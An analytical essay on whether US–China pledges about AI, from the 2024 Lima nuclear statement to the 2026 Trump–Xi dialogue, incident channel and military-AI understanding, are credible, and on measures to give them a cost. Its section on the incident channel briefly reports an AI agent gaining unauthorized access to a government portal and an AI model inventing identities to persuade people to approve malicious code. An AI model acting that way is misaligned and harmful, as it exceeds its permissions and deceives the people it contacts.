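A rival could ask to see the rules that require an officer's approval, or watch officers give it in an exercise. But an officer who has accepted the software's advice 100 times may have checked it each time or just pressed the button. To find out which, the rival would need to know what the officer saw, how long the decision took and whether the officer had ever rejected the advice. Even an honest government would hesitate to share this, because an enemy that understood the warning system could learn to deceive it, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

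### What such pledges can still achieve

These promises can be defended even if they do not reveal a government's intentions. A general promise may be the only kind of nuclear agreement that both governments will accept, and it could lead to something better. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) points out that China has traditionally valued broad declarations, rules of behavior and self-restraint, while the United States has preferred numerical limits and detailed verification. The Nautilus Institute's *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* makes a related case for informal initiatives that address dangerous actions instead of military capabilities.

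One possible benefit is a shared norm, a standard that governments feel they should meet even without a legal duty. Detargeting did spread. Russia and the United States adopted it in January 1994, Britain detargeted its missiles on its own initiative, and China made the promise to Russia and then to the United States. In January 2022 these four governments and France declared that none of their nuclear weapons targeted each other or any other state. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and publicly put its nuclear forces on higher readiness. Governments evidently found the promise easy to repeat, but its spread does not show that it restrained them.

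The norm of human control is newer, and the Lima sentence put China on record supporting it for the first time. Other governments can now quote Xi's commitment back to China, much as Britain did in 2018 with China's promises on hacking. They would still need evidence of a breach before they could accuse China of breaking the commitment.

A promise could also help officials who already favor restraint. A Chinese officer who opposed an automated launch system could cite Xi's agreement with Biden, which might carry some weight in a one-party state. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Chinese debates on nuclear command are secret. The American record offers little support for the idea. Military planners added China to the war plan in 1998 despite the detargeting agreement, and the Defense Department's policy on human control predated the 2024 pledge by two years.

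The evidence that such promises open technical talks is mixed. Clinton and Jiang agreed to consult more on arms control, but relations soon worsened. In 1999, a congressional committee issued a report on China, NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China tested a new long-range missile (Council on Foreign Relations, 2005). China suspended arms control talks after the bombing. The Lima agreement came after a dialogue on AI had begun, so it was partly a product of talks. Sullivan called it a foundation for work on nuclear risks but would not predict any further steps. Asked whether the Trump administration would carry out the agreement, he said he had received no assurances of any kind.

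Such pledges are easiest to defend when each side wrongly fears what the other will do. If Washington believed that Beijing was about to automate its nuclear forces, it might feel pressure to automate its own, even though both would prefer to keep humans in charge. A clear statement from Xi could reduce that pressure, and he would give up almost nothing by making it. But Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that either country would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, so the White House had no urgent fear for the statement to correct. The statement might be more useful in a later crisis, when rumors of automation would be more alarming, though an anxious government would then want better evidence than a pledge made in 2024.

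Such pledges can also reassure people too much. Blair complained that Clinton and Yeltsin had created a widespread impression that their missiles no longer posed an immediate threat. In December 1994 the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said that Russian missiles "no longer target American cities or citizens", according to a chronology in J. Michael Waller's *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997), though no American official could have verified that. The Lima sentence could mislead people similarly if legislators took it to mean that AI in nuclear command was no longer a danger and stopped asking how the two militaries use software to detect an attack and advise their leaders.

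## The Trump–Xi statements on AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to start a dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they also agreed that humans must take part in major military actions. That would extend the promise about nuclear weapons that Xi had made to Biden in Lima. The September agreements are the easiest to examine because the two governments published nearly identical versions of them.

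### The agreement to talk

Trump's state visit to China on May 13–15 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that Guo was confirming what Bessent had already said.

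The agreement revived official talks on AI between the two governments. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that they had last held such talks in May 2024, when Biden was president. Xiao does not expect dialogue to end the competition, but thinks it could help both countries manage shared risks and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis. Xiao argues that the two countries are converging on safety, citing the heads of leading AI companies in both, including Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, who have begun to speak publicly about preparing for AI that matches human abilities. But these remarks are evidence of the companies' concerns, which the governments may not share.

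Other specialists expected less. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, thought the summit had been "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

Agreeing to talk reveals little about a government's intentions. A government that planned to exploit its rival would also agree, since it might learn something at the meetings. The promise to talk is at least easy to check, and the two governments kept it within about four months. In September they held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

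### Two texts for one bargain

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 p.m. on Friday, September 25, which was already Saturday in Beijing. China published its own list of results that Saturday, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces it in full. Each government included three sentences on AI. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

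| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
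| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

Officials almost certainly negotiated these sentences together. Other parts of the two documents match less well. For example, the White House announced that China planned to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, but the Chinese list does not mention coal. Each government was evidently willing to publish things the other left out, so the close match on AI suggests that both accepted the wording.

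The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" mattered little in practice because the first exchange had already taken place. The difference over the date could have mattered more. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. A session in late November would have satisfied the Chinese wording, and also the American if "by November" includes November itself, as most readers would probably assume. Neither government gave a day or a place, or said who would attend.

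The two governments' accounts differ more clearly on terminology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. Two days later Guo still used the usual term, in remarks reported in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Either Beijing had not agreed to the change, or it thought the change applied only to American documents.

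The choice of name matters because the Trump administration uses "SI" for all AI, while many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that "SI incident" covers only accidents with such systems. The episode also shows that an American account of what Xi accepted can differ from what his government then does.

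China made larger claims in its readout of the leaders' talks on September 24, which *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length. According to the readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". In the same account, Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning. When the matched texts came out, neither mentioned misuse or human control, so the two governments' common wording covered much less than Xi had proposed.

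### "Exactly where it is"

A few hours before those talks, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it.

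The post is compatible with the announcement of a new dialogue and a new channel, because neither agreement limits what either country may build or how it may use what it builds. Trump was willing to exchange views about AI and to receive warnings about accidents, as long as nothing slowed American companies down. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

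Trump was partly right about China's position. ChinaTechNews reports that both he and the Chinese leadership had at first criticized proposals to restrict AI development. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to benefit the United States. But Beijing wanted more than Trump did. On September 28 Guo stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both governments could agree to "exchange views" without settling this disagreement.

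Trump's post is more believable than most statements about restraint, because governments usually have reason to exaggerate how much they will hold back, and he said publicly that he planned no new restraint. He may have been speaking mainly to supporters and AI companies, but Beijing could read the post too.

Trump's disclaimer also made an audience cost less likely, because he had told his followers beforehand that nothing would change. If he later let the dialogue lapse, few of them would feel misled. In 1982 Reagan put his own reading of the Taiwan communiqué into a classified memorandum, whereas Trump's disclaimer was public, so Beijing at least knew how little he meant to promise.

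### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published texts omit that threshold and do not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", which is no more precise.

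Two accidents from the summer show why a threshold matters. ChinaTechNews reports that in June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. China was not the victim in either case, so an American official applying a national security test might have seen no reason to call Beijing. Calling would also have meant telling a rival about a weakness in one of America's most valuable products. Chinese officials might still have wanted a warning, because their own companies build similar agents.

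Neither government has said publicly which office will run the channel. Bessent has led for the United States, and the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, so economic officials may end up in charge. They meet often and know each other, which could help. But if an AI agent attacked a power grid, the people who understood what had happened would probably work in intelligence, the armed forces or the company that built the agent. According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An accident with a military AI system could fall under either the channel or the memorandum, and officials might lose time in a crisis working out which to use.

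The published texts also impose no duties once one government has alerted the other. The recipient does not have to reply, and the sender does not have to shut down the system, share technical records or explain later what went wrong. The 2015 dialogue on cybercrime was more specific, since it was supposed to review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help.

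These duties largely determine what an alert can reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent running in the United States disables the computers of a Chinese port. Before it hears anything from Washington, Beijing puts the chance of an accident at 70% and the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Washington would call to report an accident 90% of the time. It would also call after 60% of deliberate attacks, to pass them off as accidents. A call would then raise Beijing's estimate that the damage was accidental only to 78%:

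(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78.

Now suppose that the rules require the caller to stop the agent within an hour and hand over its records. A government that has had an accident still complies 90% of the time, but one that ordered the attack complies only 10% of the time, because the records might expose it. Compliance would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident to 95%. The duty works as a costly signal because complying is much riskier for a government that is lying about an attack than for one that has had an accident.

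Without a clear threshold for reporting, a government that hides an accident can also be hard to accuse of a breach, because it can always answer that the incident was not serious enough to report. If there were a clear threshold, hiding an incident that met it would be a breach, and the other government could complain once it found out.

The channel could still be useful in its present form. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a war over a malfunction, so even cheap talk could calm a crisis, though it helps least when the rival already suspects a lie. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Leaders don't need elaborate rules to tell each other over a phone line that something has gone wrong.

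### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On November 10, eight days before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) gathered in Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use their dialogue there to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. He also expected them to exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This was more specific than anything in the September texts, but it was the US government's expectation, and China had not published it as a promise.

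It is unclear whether the session took place. Bessent's account of the trip on November 20, as Reuters reported it, described an understanding on military AI but did not mention an exchange of testing methods. China disclosed more about trade. Its commerce ministry announced on November 19 that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

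The promise may also be too vague for anyone to say that a government broke it. The September texts mention only an "exchange". The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, said this appeared to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described it as an AI-specific dialogue. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen and, by Trump's account, talked about AI. Both governments could therefore claim to have held the exchange on time even if their experts never met.

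Each government knows whether its officials met the other's, even if the public does not. If one side had failed to turn up, the other would have learned something about how seriously that side took the arrangement. But if neither government had announced the absence, voters, legislators and allies would not have known and could not have reacted.

Each government could learn more from a real exchange of testing methods than it did from the September texts. When officials explain how they test models for dangerous abilities, they also reveal whether they test for them at all. They might withhold their best methods or describe an unusually careful company as typical. But inventing a testing program that stands up to an expert's questions is harder than signing a statement. In October, well after the leaders had announced the dialogue, specialists at the Brookings Institution in Washington were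 still discussing practical ways to conduct it (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

### Bessent's account of the military understanding

Bessent described the agreement on military AI in three different ways in a television interview on November 20, the day after the leaders met. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without "a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

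These versions would allow very different things. A commander who orders an operation and then lets software choose targets for a week would comply with the last version, since a human launched the operation, but not with the first, since no human took part in the individual targeting decisions. "Major" could exclude a drone strike, a cyberattack or the interception of a ship. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation without reading it is involved.

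All three versions cover more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments included the Lima statement in their readouts, while the detailed account of Shenzhen comes from Bessent alone, and it is not clear that Beijing has endorsed his wording. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by November 28 how the understanding would work.

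Bessent was probably broadly right. Xi had said in September that humans must keep control of AI, and he had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. Bessent had also been the first to describe the May agreement, which China confirmed within days. Trump told reporters in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good.

But the White House had also said in September that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", and China kept calling it "AI". Bessent had a motive to make the understanding sound firm. He presented it as one of the major achievements of a trip that Reuters judged to have produced few tangible victories. Trump may also have meant less by "guardrails" than the word suggests. On the day he met Xi, he rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls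 for safety cooperation*, 2026).

A Chinese text would matter because people other than Trump could quote it. If Xi told Trump in private that humans would take part in major military decisions, Trump can hold him to it. But Chinese officials, citizens and foreign governments could not quote that promise back to Xi the way Britain quoted China's written promises on hacking. Because only an American official has described the assurance, Beijing could also deny the wording without contradicting anything it had published.

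Bessent's public description creates a small commitment for the American side. If the armed forces later let software launch a major operation, critics in Congress could cite the interview. But they would first have to learn about the software, and most of the relevant procedures are secret.

### The chip restrictions

On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one that China could buy, and only with a license.

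The restrictions do not contradict the assurance as Bessent described it. The United States can keep its own officers in charge of decisions to launch military operations and still try to limit how much computing power China can obtain to build powerful AI. Bessent himself said that the need for a human in major operations had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

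Beijing has reason to see the two as connected. In the White House in September, according to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". Tighter chip restrictions are a way of guarding against China. They also cost American companies sales, so they are stronger evidence of what Washington wants than a sentence that required no sacrifice. They show that Washington means to stay ahead, which China already knew, but they are little evidence of whether American commanders will let software start a battle.

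The timing may even have made the assurance easier for Trump to give. His administration had just taken a hard line on chips, so he could accept a promise about human involvement without looking soft on China, especially since the promise did not slow American companies down. For Xi, the timing meant that agreeing brought no relief from the restrictions.

The chip restrictions are a weak way to enforce the assurance because Washington did not offer to relax them if China kept humans in charge, or threaten to tighten them if it did not. China would face them either way. The 2018 tariffs were a weak penalty for hacking for the same reason. If the United States made access to chips depend on China's conduct, it could withhold shipments when China broke the assurance, but it would need some way to find out how Chinese officers use AI.

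Yoder's argument about power also applies. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in developing its own chips. If he is right, Chinese officials have to ask whether the United States would still insist on human involvement once its military AI was much faster and more reliable than China's. They cannot learn this from an American promise made before then. American officials have to ask the same about China in case Bessent is wrong.

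### The declaration with Putin

On the day Trump and Xi met, they also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin. It is a useful comparison because all three leaders agreed to a single text, which is more formal than matched statements and much more formal than a minister's interview. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

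The nuclear sentence dates from 1985, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it, and the five established nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The promised dialogue had no date, whereas the September texts on AI at least named a month. The leaders did not announce talks on a treaty to reduce their arsenals. Trump has sought such a treaty since his first term, but China refuses to join one because its arsenal is much smaller. The leaders also did not mention Russia's war in Ukraine or the American conflict with Iran.

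On the day of the announcement, Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. A leader who wanted to bind himself to the declaration would hardly have said this. Like Trump's post in September, the remark lowered expectations and so reduced the embarrassment that a later breach would cause.

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the nuclear sentence "positive" but wanted action on disarmament. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London was most interested in the leaders' pledge to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Putin in 2023. The immunity pledge is probably the most believable in the document, because protecting officials from foreign courts suits all three governments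 and none of them needs the threat of a penalty to keep it.

The declaration did hurt Trump politically, but the objection was to his appearing with Xi and Putin. Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal of the United States. In signaling terms, this political damage is a sunk cost. Trump's willingness to accept it is some evidence of how much he wanted the meeting. It does not show whether he will work to reduce nuclear risks or just wanted the publicity, since he would have faced the same criticism either way.

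### Cost, observability, audience and prior policy

The 2026 statements differ less in what they cost their authors than in how easily anyone could detect a breach.

| Statement | Cost of making it | Chance of detecting a breach | Audience best placed to react | Earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, May and September | Officials' time | High for the other government, lower for the public | The other government | Official AI talks in May 2024 |
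| Incident channel, September | Little until a government has to send an alert | Low, because no public threshold exists | The other government, or a third country that an incident harms | The 2015 cybercrime hotline |
| Human involvement in major military actions, November | None visible | Very low | Insiders who know the command procedures | American policy on nuclear decisions since 2022, and the Lima statement |
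| Three-power declaration on nuclear war, November | Criticism of Trump for holding the summit | Certain if nuclear war begins, low for preparations | Every other country | The same sentence in 1985 and 2022 |

The incident channel is the most likely of these to become a credible signal, because using it honestly can hurt a government. The government has to admit that one of its systems, or one of its companies' systems, has failed. It might also reveal how the system works and invite a demand for compensation. The first report from Washington or Beijing of an embarrassing accident that the other had not noticed will be a better signal than any of the summit texts. Until then, a government that never intends to use the channel can agree to it at little risk.

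The understanding on military AI scores worst, even though it contains the biggest promise. Like the Lima statement, it probably requires neither government to change what it already does at the highest level. The harder cases are at lower levels, where software can act faster without waiting for an officer's approval, and Bessent's word "major" may exclude all of them.

Congress could become a more demanding audience. Republicans lost control of it in the November elections, and Schumer's reaction to Shenzhen suggests that Democrats will look for faults in agreements with Xi. They could hold hearings on whether the dialogue met, who answers the incident channel and what Trump told Xi about military AI. But a party that attacks a president for being too close to Beijing may not attack him for breaking a promise to Beijing, and could just as easily question why he made the promise.

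Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Neither would gain much from an open breach just before the meeting, so good behavior in this period will be weak evidence of what either government will do when no summit is near.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if that were true, the assurance would not cover the period after Trump's term ends in January 2029, and both the climate announcement and the hacking pledge weakened when an American president left office. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press after the September summit that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy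 could. That would require officials to keep talking after their leaders have gone, and the governments have not yet publicly named those officials.

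## Measures proposed to give an AI declaration a cost

Breaking the AI promises that Trump and Xi made in 2026 would cost either government little, and researchers have proposed ways to raise that cost. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists acts that would make a government's or a company's intentions on AI more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) take the most extreme case, asking how the United States could convince an adversary that it would not use far superior AI to threaten the adversary's survival.

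### CSET's examples and what became of them

CSET sorts its examples under Quek's four mechanisms. Its examples of tying hands are national policy statements on AI, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models. Companies have readily made testing commitments, and by September 2023, 15 of them had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Joe Biden then issued an executive order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reminded its audience in June.

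CSET suggests creating sunk costs by licensing or registering algorithms and investing heavily in places to test them. The United States has done much more testing than licensing. AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In June Trump ordered a 30-day review of the most capable new models, but companies may decline it and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the review's rules. In September ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, posted a coalition letter urging Trump to release them. Secret rules may improve safety, but Beijing cannot read them,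 so they cannot reassure it.

Two examples of installment costs are tools that account for the chips in data centers and continuing verification of AI systems. Neither appears in the US–China texts of 2026.

CSET's reducible costs include investment in models whose reasoning people can inspect, help with drafting standards, and alternative designs for AI systems. These are weak signals of restraint, because a model that engineers can inspect is as useful to a government that plans to cheat as to one that plans to comply.

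CSET also warns that signals can cost more than the sender intended. When Washington promotes "democratic AI", for example, it may alienate partners who do not share its values and invite charges of hypocrisy. The report recommends rehearsing signals in tabletop exercises with rivals as well as allies. The new US–China dialogue would be a natural place for such an exercise, since each side could learn how the other would interpret an ambiguous alert before a real one occurred.

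### A promise not to use overwhelming power

Patell and Guest worry that China might attack first if American companies came close to building AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. China might conclude that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a mistaken fear of it could still cause a war. They therefore want the United States to show that it would not "trample" other countries, their word for using AI to threaten a state's survival.

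One objection is that this would be a concession to an adversary. The reply is that the United States would be acting in its own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability when it could have built them to win a nuclear war.

The first near-term measure they propose is diplomacy. They accept that private assurances are cheap talk, but argue that officials who keep meeting can renew an assurance as governments and intentions change. Washington could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how they want their AI to behave. Such a clause would be a modest signal, because anyone with a model's files can cheaply train it to ignore the rule. Limits built into the chips would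 be harder to remove, but the technology may need several more years of work.

Other measures would change who in Washington learns about a new weapon and who can object to it. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop using waivers that keep its most secret programs from all but a few members of Congress, at least for weapons derived from AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any use of force against a foreign state, and could narrow the exceptions that let a president delay reports on covert action. These rules would need careful drafting, because older definitions might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, whereas such a strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

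Some of these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its rules for AI-derived weapons, Beijing might infer that such weapons were close, and speed up its own programs.

Patell and Guest also describe three speculative mechanisms that would do more than embarrass a government that broke its word:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable under another party's control and lose it if it attacked. They favor AI chips housed abroad, which American companies could go on using remotely while the host country kept the power to seize or destroy them.
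- **Active shields.** Engineers would build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that switch off when they enter another country's airspace.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centers.

The third mechanism has a precedent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But an automatic penalty needs a trigger that neither side can fake or block. An adversary might forge evidence of an American attack to trigger the destruction of American data centers, and a government planning a real attack might jam the sensors. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today, and they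 do not claim that it should.

### When the gain exceeds any penalty

The most serious difficulty for all these measures is how much a state could gain by breaking its pledge. Patell and Guest set this out in a simple model. State A pledges restraint and suffers a penalty *m* if it breaks the pledge. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If B waits, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A would gain *V* from exploiting it if A is aggressive and nothing if A is restrained.

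An aggressive A keeps the pledge only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. When it is, both types make the pledge and keep it. B learns nothing about A's intentions but is safe anyway, so a penalty can make a promise reliable without making it informative. B can tell the types apart by whether A pledges only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight a war now than hold the advantage and leave it unused. Even then, the penalty would have to be at least *V* + *c*.

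In this model, sunk and installment costs do not distinguish a restrained government from an aggressive one. The aggressive government has more to gain, so it will accept any cost that the restrained one will. The upfront cost in the earlier worked example failed for the same reason.

There is good reason to doubt that *m* could match *V*. American voters might forgive a breach that left the country stronger, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need the goodwill of foreign governments. Patell and Guest still expect some audience cost, because a country that ruled by force would give up the benefits of being trusted and prosperous. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment on East Asia, from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But they think reputation alone would probably not be enough.

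Intentions can also change. Suppose B would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled. B should then wait only while it puts the chance of being trampled at 10% or less. A sincere pledge is not enough if B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a more aggressive president will be in office when the advantage arrives.

Patell and Guest's main reply is that a real adversary would be unsure of almost everything the objection assumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that Washington would then exploit it. The combined risk is 15%, above the 10% at which war becomes the better choice. If restraint measures reduced the chance of exploitation to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 9%. If Beijing were instead certain that the advantage was possible and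 that the United States would get it first, the measures would have to reduce the chance of exploitation to 10%. The advantage might also be temporary, and the measures would then need to hold only until China caught up.

This is a good argument that modest measures could prevent a war, but it does not make the promise itself more reliable. If the United States did win a decisive advantage, China's earlier doubts would no longer protect it.

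Uncertainty about who will win the AI race also helps, because a government that might lose has reason to want both sides bound before the result is known. This incentive weakens once one side thinks it is far ahead, as Bessent thinks the United States is in chips.

Measures that take effect early answer the objection best. A promise not to exploit an advantage can be broken only when the victim is too weak to respond, but a government that promised to declare its large data centers would break its word as soon as it hid one, while its rival could still retaliate. Chips held abroad work similarly. The host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to recover them and defeat its adversary at the same moment. The amount at stake also matters, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

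The objection applies less to the promises that Trump and Xi have made. A government that hid an AI accident or let software launch one raid would gain something, but far less than permanent dominance, and it would still have to trade and negotiate with other countries afterward. Ordinary penalties could deter such breaches if they could be detected.

### Seven ways to back a US–China statement

The table compares measures that the two governments could attach to a statement on AI.

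| Measure | What a breach costs | Who imposes the cost | How others detect a breach | How easily a government can reverse the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Lost funding, hearings, court cases | Congress and courts in the US, the party leadership in China | Reports to legislators, leaks | Hard in the US, easy in China if the leadership agrees |
| Published, dated targets | Embarrassment when the date passes | Opponents, the press, other governments | Anyone can check a measurable target | Easy, but the change is visible |
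| Outside audits | A bad report, and lost contracts if buyers act on it | Regulators, customers, or the rival if it sees the report | Inspection of records and systems | Easy, by dismissing the auditor |
| Shared incident reports | Greater suspicion at the next accident | The rival | Victims, security companies, intelligence agencies | Very easy, by staying silent |
| Chip accounting | The rival drops its own limits | The rival | Inspections, sales records, electricity use | Easy to stop, but hard to stop unnoticed |
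| Reciprocal steps in stages | The rival withholds its next step | The rival | Depends on the step | Easy for paper promises, slow for dismantled equipment |
| Links to trade terms | Tariffs or lost export licenses | The rival | Needs one of the other measures | Easy, and the rival's own companies may ask for it |

A workable package would need at least one measure that can detect a breach (audits or chip accounting) and at least one that punishes it (trade terms or staged steps), because no measure in the table does both.

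Inspectors can account for chips that both sides know about by checking a small sample. If a country had registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who checked 300 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they could not find unregistered chips, such as smuggled or domestically made ones. Patell and Guest similarly argue that it is difficult to show that a known AI system is harmless, and that showing no secret one exists may require intrusive tracking of computing power across the country. A chip count also measures only how much computing power a country has, not what its officers do with it, so it could support a limit on training very large models but not the understanding that humans will take part in major military decisions.

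Dividing an agreement into steps reduces what either side can gain by cheating at any one of them. Suppose an exploiter would gain 6 by cheating on a whole agreement and 4 by keeping it, so it cheats. If the agreement is split into six equal steps, cheating on the first gains 1 and forfeits cooperation worth 4. The exploiter does better by continuing, at least until the last step, when it has nothing further to lose. A rival who foresees this may refuse to take the last step, which removes the reason for honesty at the step before it, and so on back to the start. Governments can avoid this by leaving the sequence open-ended, unless both expect one particular step to decide the whole contest, in which case the decisive-advantage problem returns.

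Washington and Beijing could start with small steps on the incident channel. Each could name the office that runs it and then publish a threshold for reporting, after which the two could exchange records of one past accident. Each step can have a date, and an outsider could check the first two. The dates should fall well before Trump's term ends.

Trade offers the largest penalties, and negotiators could write conditions on AI into the successor to the current trade truce. The 2018 tariffs over hacking showed that the penalty would have to end when the breach ended. The size of the trade relationship also makes the threat less credible, because Beijing knows that a president who has promised farmers or chipmakers access to China will hesitate to cancel it over a disputed AI accident.

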